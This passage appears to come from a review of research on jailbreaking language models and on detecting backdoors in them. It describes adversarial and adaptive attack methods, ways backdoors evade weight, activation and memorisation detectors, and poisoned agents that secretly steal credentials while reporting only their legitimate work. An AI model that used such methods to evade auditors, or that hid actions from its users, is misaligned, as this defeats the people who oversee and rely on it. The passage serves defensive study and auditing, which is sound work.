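Scaling up improved robustness, but slowly. The study's best network classified 74% of attacked images correctly, three points above the previous record, while the best accuracy on clean images was close to 100%. The formula predicted that accuracy on attacked images would level off at about 90%. People also scored about 90% in a small test, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. Reaching that level with 2024 methods would have taken about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors then available.

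### Size and adversarial training in language models

An attacker cannot change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel, so attacks on language models search for words or tokens to add or replace. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest comparison across model sizes. They turned Pythia models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters into classifiers for six tasks, such as recognising spam, and models from the newer Qwen2.5 family into classifiers for four of those tasks. An automated search then added a few tokens to each text. They counted an attack as successful if it made a correct answer wrong within a fixed number of search steps per text.

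Howe and colleagues found that increasing a model's size did not, by itself, reliably make it harder to fool. On film reviews, the attack fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. On a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among Qwen2.5 chatbots that already had safety training, each increase in size improved resistance to attack. The researchers attribute this to the safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently.

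Their adversarial training results support this reading. Each round trained the model on 1,000 texts, some of them attacked. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more computation overall, because each round took more. When the attack's added tokens came shortly before the end of the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their protection, while some small ones stopped improving. No model was reliably protected when the tokens came at the beginning, so even the largest had learned a fairly narrow defence.

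Howe and colleagues then compared costs. Let *D* be the computation spent on adversarial training and *A* the computation an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time. For a model of a given size, *A* grew roughly as

*A* ∝ *D*^*s*, with *s* below 1.

If *s* were 0.5, doubling the defender's compute would force the attacker to use only 41% more. By this measure the attacker had the advantage at every size. But the curves for larger models were higher, so the same amount of defensive compute forced the attacker to use more, and Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if this continues. The slope also doesn't account for the defender training only once, while the attacker needs more compute for each new text. On the other hand, an attacker who needs only one success can choose the easiest target.

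This study used small models by today's standards, and mostly classifiers. Newer work on chatbots agrees that size is a poor guide:

- *JailBound* (2026) attacked three families of open-weight models. Success did not fall steadily with size, and was highest at 14 billion parameters for Qwen2.5, 9 billion for Qwen3.5 and 12 billion for Gemma.
- *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compared seven open-weight models. Larger ones tended to be more robust (a rank correlation of −0.64), but with so few models this could be chance (*p* = 0.12). Attacks succeeded 62.0% of the time on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters and 18.4% on a Llama model with 8 billion, so training evidently matters a great deal.
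- *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. Of three sizes, the middle one was generally the most robust, and one kind of attack worked better as size increased.

Attacking a larger model takes more computation because each query does. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measured this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and found that the computation needed for an attack can increase without an equal gain in robustness. The extra expense may deter a hobbyist, but a well-funded attacker can afford it.

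### Longer reasoning as a defence

A basic weakness of adversarial training is that the defender has to know in advance what kinds of changes the attacker will make. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tried a defence that does not require this knowledge. They let two early OpenAI reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering, without training them against the attacks.

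In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker used to push it towards a particular wrong answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained hostile instructions. Attacks generally succeeded more often when the attacker put in more effort, but at most levels of effort the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer. In a few tests the rate rose at first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions properly.

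The team also had 40 people attack o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without telling them which level they faced. It collected 20 successful prompts at each level and then tried each set at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (shortest) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (longest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success of prompts written for other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

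The longest reasoning doubled the work these attackers had to do, a much smaller gain than the fall towards zero in the arithmetic tests. The bottom row shows that reasoning helped against prompts written for a different level, but the results hardly improved after the third level.

Longer reasoning did not help in several cases:

- When the rule itself was vague, an automated attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke the rule. It succeeded within a few attempts at every level. Zaremba and colleagues blame a mismatch between the grader and the model's rules, but a real attacker might still get something useful.
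- Some inputs made the models reason less than they were supposed to, which brought back much of the vulnerability. This worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. A developer can at least watch for unusually short reasoning.
- At all but the lowest level, the attack succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical ones. The models seemed to get stuck in unproductive loops, and an attacker might be able to cause this deliberately.

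Wu and Xiang (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that extra reasoning can make smaller open models more robust, but found that longer reasoning consistently reduces robustness if the attacker can see it. One likely reason is that a longer text has more places where forbidden or secret material can appear. If each step had a 1% chance of revealing it, ten steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and a hundred steps about 63%. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for instance through adversarial training. Reasoning therefore seems to supplement such training but cannot replace it.

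### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

A fixed test replays attacks that somebody wrote before seeing the model. A developer can train against these attacks or similar ones, so a good score may show only that the model resists them. An adaptive attacker adjusts each attempt based on the model's last response.

The difference is large in frontier models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with 7,826 harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Attacks that only disguised the wording of a request almost never worked. The success rates for two stronger kinds of attack, among prompts that each model answered, were as follows.

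| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt at persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |
| Adaptive search over many attempts | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |

Single attempts succeed about 14 times as often against Fable 5's successor as against Fable 5, but adaptive attackers succeed against the two at similar rates. The newest of the three models did worst on both measures, so newer versions are not automatically more robust. These figures cannot show the effect of size, because Anthropic does not publish its models' parameter counts and the models also differ in training.

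The success rate also doesn't measure how much an attacker gains. A jailbreak often makes a model's answers worse. Zhu, Wang and colleagues measured this loss with 28 jailbreaks on five benchmarks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it reasoned for as long as possible. Even if attacks succeeded equally often on both, an attacker would get a larger share of the stronger model's abilities, which are greater to begin with.

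### Separating size from training

Most comparisons don't separate the effect of size from that of training, because developers rarely give small and large models the same safety training. A developer could separate them by training models of, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters on the same data and making three versions of each: one with no safety training, one trained on a fixed number of adversarial examples, and one with adversarial training in proportion to its pretraining compute. Testing every version with short and long reasoning would show whether the benefits of size, adversarial training and longer reasoning are additive.

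Adaptive attackers should then get the same budget against every model, in both money and attempts, and some should use methods that were not used in the training. The most useful result would be the cost of reaching a given success rate, such as 10%, because a defence that only slows attackers down would still raise that cost. The attacker's goal should be unambiguous, such as extracting a secret code from the model's instructions, so that measuring success doesn't require deciding what counts as harmful. The tests also need to be large, because distinguishing a success rate of 10% from one of 12% with reasonable confidence takes about 3,800 requests per model, far more than many published comparisons use.

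## Can auditors find a backdoor without knowing its trigger?

An auditor checking a finished model for a backdoor knows neither the trigger nor the payload, rarely has any poisoned examples, and may have no clean version of the model for comparison. Ordinary test questions almost never contain the trigger, and trying every possible phrase would take far too long. Auditors can narrow the search by analysing the weights, working backwards from the model's behaviour to the trigger (trigger inversion), getting the model to repeat poisoned training examples, or examining its internal activity.

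Some of these methods only classify a model as clean or backdoored, while others also produce a candidate trigger that the auditor can test. Having a trigger to test matters when backdoors are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 models on a sharing site has a backdoor, and a method catches 90% of them but also flags 5% of clean models. Out of 10,000 models, it will flag 9 with backdoors and about 500 without. If it also produces candidate triggers, the auditor can test those triggers and rule out most of the 500 clean models.

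### The TrojAI programme

The largest trial of such methods was TrojAI, which began in 2020 under IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026) reports its results. Research teams wrote programs that examine a model and estimate whether it has a backdoor. The standards institute NIST ran these programs on models the teams had never seen, using machines without a network connection so that nobody could solve a case by hand. The test team trained 19,264 models in total, about half with backdoors. They ranged from tiny networks for tasks such as recognising malware to language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

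| Round | Labelled models for developing detectors | Models held back for testing | Average file size per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 200 | 0.1 GB |
| Sentiment classification, March 2021 | 1,656 | 1,008 | 0.01 GB |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 120 | 720 | 0.3 GB |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 121 | 365 | 0.3 GB |
| Large language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 | 12.7 GB |
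| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 | 2.2 GB |

Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the parameters without running the model. It was fast, and it worked best on small models when the teams had a set of reference models. It was much less effective on large, complex models, because the traces of a backdoor no longer stood out statistically. One would expect this if a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of parameters. For example, 2,000 parameters make up 0.03% of a model with 7 million, but only 0.00003% of a model with 7 billion.

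A lack of examples may also explain part of the decline. The table shows that teams had 1,000 or more labelled models to learn from in some early rounds, but only about a dozen in the rounds with large language models. Auditors would face the same shortage, since they can't train a thousand large language models either. The test sets were also small, so a detector that judged all 12 test models correctly in April 2024 could still be wrong about a fifth of such models.

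Trigger inversion takes much more computation, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as the models grew. For an image classifier *f*, the standard method takes each class *t* in turn and searches for the smallest patch that makes the network assign ordinary images *x* to that class:

minimise over *m* and *p* the average of *L*(*f*((1 − *m*)*x* + *mp*), *t*) + λ‖*m*‖₁.

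Here *m* marks the pixels that the patch covers, *p* gives the patch's colours, *L* is small when the network outputs *t*, and λ sets the penalty for large patches. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, that patch is probably a trigger.

Text makes this search harder, because tokens can't change gradually as pixels can. A language model can also output any text, whereas a classifier with ten classes has only ten possible payloads. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public contest in which gradient-based searches achieved a recall of only about 16% on triggers in Pythia models, roughly the same as random sentences would. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models make traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Research published within weeks of their report suggests that this was too pessimistic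 for triggers that are fixed phrases.

### Backdoors that nobody planted

Detectors in TrojAI often flagged clean models. Some of these models made many mistakes on one class, which looks like a payload. Others were vulnerable to adversarial patches, which look like triggers. The test team tried to limit both problems by training its models to be accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, but the research teams still had to filter out false alarms.

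Other alarms revealed a real weakness. If every cow in a network's training images stands on grass, the network may learn to label any image of grass "cow". Reese and colleagues found that models often learn such shortcuts, which amount to natural backdoors. Nobody planted them, but an attacker who discovers one may be able to use it like a planted one. Trigger inversion finds both kinds because it relies only on the model's behavior. Language models can also acquire triggers that nobody chose. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on recipes for poisonous fish, it began to give hostile answers to questions that mentioned the sea.

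Whether a natural backdoor counts as a false alarm depends on the auditor's purpose. A company deciding whether to use a model should worry about any easy way to control its output, whether or not someone planted it. An investigator who suspects a supplier of sabotage needs evidence beyond the backdoor itself, and even the training data may not be enough, as Khaddaj and colleagues showed in their snowplough example. Natural backdoors also distort published error rates, because a benchmark that labels every unpoisoned model as clean will count finding one as a false alarm.

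### Naming a trigger from the weights alone

The simplest weight analysis only gives a verdict on the whole model. Khilar's method, published in November 2026, tries to name part of the trigger without ever running the suspect model. It works on a fine-tuned model whose original, the base model, is available and trustworthy:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's. The difference Δ*W* for each matrix shows what fine-tuning changed.
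2. Run the base model to find the typical input *x*ₗ[*k*] that each token *k* in the vocabulary produces at layer *l*.
3. Calculate how much fine-tuning changed the layer's response to that token, σₗ(*k*) = average of ‖Δ*W* *x*ₗ[*k*]‖ over the matrices that read the input.
4. Compare this with the same figure for a handful of clean fine-tuned models, *z*ₗ(*k*) = (σₗ(*k*) − clean average) / clean standard deviation.
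5. Take each token's highest *z* over the early layers and report the top-scoring token with at least three letters.

The fourth step is essential because all fine-tuning changes a model's response to some tokens more than others. When Khilar ranked tokens without this step, the scores from two unrelated clean models correlated at 0.78. In one comparison, the full method recovered the trigger in all three cases, while the version without the step recovered it in none.

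Khilar fixed the method before building the final test backdoors, which makes the main result more convincing. In two models with roughly 360 million parameters, one of which has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 cases. The training data also contained harmless decoy phrases that shared words with the trigger, so the method was not merely detecting frequent phrases.

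However, an attacker who knows the method can train the model so that the trigger no longer ranks first, and doing so did not reduce attack success or clean accuracy. Another of Khilar's results may explain why. Resetting every weight that the method reads to its original value left the attack success rate at 97%. The trigger evidently leaves its trace in weights that the backdoor hardly depends on, so removing the trace barely weakens the backdoor.

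It is also unclear whether the method works on larger models, since Khilar tested none above half a billion parameters. Khilar cites another weight-based detector that scored an AUC of 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters but 0.65 on models with 7 billion. The AUC is the chance that a detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Khilar also cites Huster and colleagues, who observed that spare capacity in a model may hide poisoning well enough to defeat weight analysis altogether.

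### Making a model repeat its poison

Language models memorise some of their training data, and a model with a backdoor may memorise the poison especially well. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, used this to build a scanner at Microsoft that needs only the model's files:

1. Give the model only the marker that normally opens the user's turn in a conversation, and let it continue. Do this with 510 different sampling settings.
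2. Group similar outputs and look for strings that recur in at least a third of a group. Keep those from the largest group.
3. Cut these strings into short sequences of tokens, put each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and measure how the model reacts.
4. Take the ten most suspicious sequences and check whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers.

The third step relies on three signs of an active backdoor. The first concerns attention, the mechanism that determines how strongly each token draws on earlier ones. When a trigger is present, the rest of the prompt pays it little attention, as if the model were processing it separately. The second is that the model's output becomes more predictable, because it is heading for one payload. The third is that its normal answer becomes unlikely. For a candidate *c*, the scanner calculates

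*S*(*c*) = γ × attention from prompt to candidate + δ × entropy of the output + ζ × log-probability of the normal answer,

averaged over the prompts, where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and entropy measures unpredictability. The lowest scores are the most suspicious.

The scanner does not have to find the exact trigger. In backdoored copies of one very small model, a single token from a five-token trigger produced the payload about half the time. Other models required a closer match to the trigger, and Bullwinkel and colleagues saw no clear link between a model's size and how close the match had to be.

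| Model with a fixed hostile sentence as payload | Parameters | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million | 5 of 6 |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | about 4 billion | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | 10 of 12 |
| OpenHermes | 13 billion | 1 of 1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 14 billion | 3 of 3 |

In total, the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors, with no sign that those in larger models were harder to find. It also found 5 of 6 backdoors that made models write insecure code. In one of these five, the recovered phrase did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. None of 13 clean models set off a false alarm, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 20%. Two rival methods found fewer backdoors, and one required the auditor to know the payload.

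All 41 models had the same trigger and payload, so the results are strong evidence that the scanner works across different models and fine-tuning methods, but not across different backdoors. The scanner's last step also depends on the type of payload. For the hostile sentence, it measured whether the model's answers to different prompts became alike, and for insecure code, it used a program that looks for vulnerabilities. An auditor who does not know the payload would have to run many such checks.

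Bullwinkel and colleagues say that triggers which vary or depend on context are mostly beyond the scope of their study. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss other types, such as triggers a developer inserts to identify its own model. The scanner may also work less well on poison from the web. Bullwinkel's team planted its backdoors by fine-tuning models on the poison until they had learned it thoroughly, whereas 250 documents among trillions of tokens may leave a model with much less to repeat. Even fine-tuning does not guarantee memorisation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, from September 2026, found only weak signs of memorisation in a backdoor that its own team had planted.

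### Comparing internal activity with a clean model

Activation-matched fine-tuning does not rely on memorisation. The auditor takes a public model believed to be clean and trains it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. The auditor then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and measures how much their activity differs:

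*s*(*x*) = Σ over layers *l* of [1 − cos(*h*ₗ of the copy, *h*ₗ of the suspect)],

where *h*ₗ is the activity at layer *l* after the last token of prompt *x*.

The team tested eight backdoored models, four of which came from other researchers. Prompts with the real trigger scored between 7 and 205 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. An auditor does not have those prompts, so it matters more whether similar prompts also stand out. Near misses, which resembled triggered prompts but did not activate the backdoor, were clearly unusual in six models. In the other two, they scored less than one standard deviation above ordinary prompts, although some other related prompts stood out more.

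One backdoor responded to people obsessed with Harry Potter. Among 518 groups of test prompts, the group about Harry Potter ranked first, which would have given an auditor a good idea where to look. The test was somewhat favourable to the method, because the team had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. If the trigger is an arbitrary string, it has no related topics, so the method can't lead an auditor to it.

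The team also trained versions of this backdoor to avoid detection. In one, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 48%, and the Harry Potter group dropped to 31st place. The team concluded that evasion ruins the attack, but an attacker might well accept a backdoor that works about half the time, and an auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it.

The method also detects differences that no attacker caused. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5, prompts on subjects politically sensitive in China scored 5 standard deviations above normal, compared with less than 1 in a DeepSeek model. This shows that training changed how Qwen2.5 handles these subjects, but it doesn't show whether anyone intended a hidden behaviour.

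### Probes and sparse autoencoders

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic showed that a very simple tool could tell when one of the *Sleeper Agents* models was about to misbehave. A linear probe is a direction in the space of a model's internal activity. To build one, they compared the model's activity on pairs of contrasting statements, with no need for examples of the trigger:

*v* = average activity on one kind of statement − average activity on the other.

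If the model's activity on a prompt pointed far enough along *v*, that was a warning sign. This was an important early result, but it covered only a few models, all built by Anthropic. The probe also works on one prompt at a time, so it can flag a suspicious prompt while a model is in use but can't help an auditor choose which prompts to try.

More recent work uses sparse autoencoders, which try to undo superposition. An autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a layer's activity *x* as a sum of many possible features, only a few of which are active at once:

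*x* ≈ *b* + Σ *h*ⱼ*d*ⱼ.

Here *d*ⱼ is the direction of feature *j*, *h*ⱼ is its strength (usually zero), and *b* is a constant. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable thing, such as a language, a topic or a trigger.

Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found that backdoors with different triggers and payloads change some of the same features. They trained a classifier on the features from one backdoor and tested it on others, in six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Its AUC for separating triggered prompts from clean ones was between 0.60 and 0.81. Two versions of the 2024 probe scored between 0.40 and 0.74, and on the largest model both did slightly better than the classifier. These scores are far too low for finding a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million.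 The method also needs a clean base model and a known backdoor. Its features had weaker effects on a backdoor written directly into the weights.

A feature that reveals a trigger may not help produce the payload. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) studied Gaperon, a family of models whose developers had planted harmless triggers that switch the output from English to French or German. In the middle of the 8-billion-parameter model, one feature in the attention mechanism perfectly separated prompts containing the French trigger from other text. But switching off the selected features there had no effect on the backdoor, and strengthening them produced French on only 1% of prompts without a trigger.

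Features in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads and adds to, had much larger effects. Switching off the selected features cut the share of triggered prompts that produced French from 82% to 3%, and the share that produced German from 92% to zero. Strengthening a feature produced French on 89% of clean prompts, but the same approach failed for German, which made up less than 1% of the models' training data. An auditor could therefore use a feature to detect a backdoor and still be unable to remove the backdoor by deleting that feature.

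Antoun and colleagues chose these features by comparing triggered prompts with others, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't do. They came closer to a real audit by training autoencoders on text without triggers. These autoencoders still contained features that responded to the triggers and others that could switch the language, but they did not show how the trigger led to the payload. Finding the responsive features also still required triggered prompts. The team could not reliably train autoencoders for a 24-billion-parameter model.

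If auditors have the base model, they can train an autoencoder on the difference between its activity and the suspect model's. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave a certain year. The best feature flagged 25% of triggered prompts and no untriggered ones. That was the highest possible figure, because Kumar counted a feature as active only on the 5% of prompts where it was strongest, and triggered prompts made up 20% of the test. Autoencoders trained on both models' activity side by side found almost nothing. But Kumar, too, used the trigger to pick the best feature out of thousands, and poisoned examples made up 40% of the training data, which should make a backdoor unusually easy to see.

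### Hidden tool calls in agents

When a backdoor's payload is an action, an auditor can look for that action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to steal login credentials once the system date reached a chosen year. The agents usually made the tool call the user wanted and added a malicious one. With one attempt per request, the attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time, and the agents never mentioned the theft in their replies. They learned to report only the legitimate work, without being rewarded for hiding the theft, because the team had made each poisoned example by adding a tool call to a normal conversation and leaving the reply unchanged.

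Ordinary tests did not reveal the backdoor. The larger agent's average score on 18 benchmarks hardly differed from the original model's, and tests of safety and truthfulness did not reliably separate poisoned agents from clean ones. Three other methods did work:

- **Monitoring tool calls.** A small classifier checks every call and passes the most dangerous-looking ones to a language model, which reads the conversation and decides whether the user's request justifies them. This caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate ones, or about nine a day for an agent that makes 500 calls.
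- **Sampling at high temperature.** A model picks token *i* with probability proportional to exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*), where *z*ᵢ is its score for that token and *T* is the temperature, so a high temperature makes unlikely outputs more common. At *T* = 2, the poisoned agents made the malicious call on 2% to 4% of requests without the trigger. A clean agent never made it in 12,000 trials.
- **Comparing weights.** By one measure, the poisoned agents' weights had moved 1.5 to 2.2 times as far from the base model as those of an agent trained only on the clean conversations. The auditor has to know the training recipe to make such an agent.

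At a rate of 2%, about 150 requests at high temperature would give an auditor a 95% chance of seeing the malicious call at least once. The auditor would still have to recognise it, whereas the team searched for a command it already knew. The monitor had not seen this command in training, but every malicious call in the test used it, so the perfect detection rate is weak evidence about other payloads. An auditor could also have exposed this backdoor by setting the date forward, since nearly every request would then have triggered it. Testing a range of dates, places and tools takes little effort and should be part of any audit.

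The amount of poisoned data also affects how easy such a backdoor is to find. In 161 training runs, no backdoor formed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, 20 of the 27 backdoored agents made the malicious call on more than 2% of ordinary requests. An attacker who poisons too much of the data may therefore produce a backdoor that ordinary tests reveal.

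### How opaque large models remain

| Method | What the auditor needs | Largest model tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights (Khilar) | Base model and about five clean fine-tuned models | 0.5 billion | Attackers who know the method |
| Extracting poison (Bullwinkel and colleagues) | The model's files | 14 billion | Triggers that vary, poison the model has not memorised |
| Activation matching | A clean, similar model and varied test prompts | 9 billion | Arbitrary strings |
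| Shared features (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Clean base model, autoencoder and a known backdoor | 32 billion | Backdoors written into the weights |
| High-temperature sampling (Pallakonda and colleagues) | The weights and a way to recognise the payload | 8 billion | Payloads that look harmless |

Most of these methods need a clean model for comparison. A company that buys a fine-tuned version of a well-known model can usually get the original. But if the original contains the backdoor, subtracting its weights from the suspect model's weights cancels out the backdoor the auditor is looking for. A developer whose pretraining data was poisoned may have no clean model. This makes the Microsoft scanner's modest requirements valuable, even though its tests covered few kinds of backdoor.

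The trigger's type matters as much as the model's size. The scanner is best at fixed phrases and activation matching is best at topics and attitudes, so an auditor who ran both would cover more types of trigger than with either alone. But in nearly all the tests, researchers looked for backdoors that they or others had planted by fine-tuning, mostly with plenty of poisoned data and no attempt to hide them. When researchers did try to evade a detection method, it usually became much less reliable.

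Opacity has therefore become less of an obstacle to finding a simple backdoor in a downloaded model of up to about 14 billion parameters. There is little evidence that auditors could find one in a frontier model such as DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which has 50 times as many parameters as the largest model in the table. A dishonest supplier might also use a provably undetectable backdoor, although Kaneko's lemma rules this out for backdoors that a model learns only from labelled examples.

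### A blind test across model sizes

An experiment to settle the question could start from TrojAI's sealed tests, but it would need larger models and more determined attackers. One team would prepare models with, say, 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 billion parameters. Some would be clean, including ones with unusual but harmless fine-tuning. Others would have backdoors inserted through poisoned pretraining text, fine-tuning or direct changes to the weights, with triggers ranging from fixed phrases to dates and topics. Some attackers would know the auditors' methods in advance.

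A second team would receive only the weights and a fixed computing budget per parameter. For each model, it would report a verdict and, if possible, a trigger that the first team could check. It would then repeat the audit with access to a clean base model, to show how much that access affects the result. Any working natural backdoor the team found should be recorded separately, not counted as a false alarm.

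A test needs about 60 backdoored models at each size to distinguish a 90% detection rate from a 70% one, and about 300 clean models to show that the false alarm rate is below 1%. Fine-tuning copies of one base model could supply most of these fairly cheaply. Pretraining on poisoned data is expensive, but if a developer plants many harmless triggers in one large training run to measure how much poisoned data a backdoor needs, it could also give that model to auditors and count how many triggers they recover.
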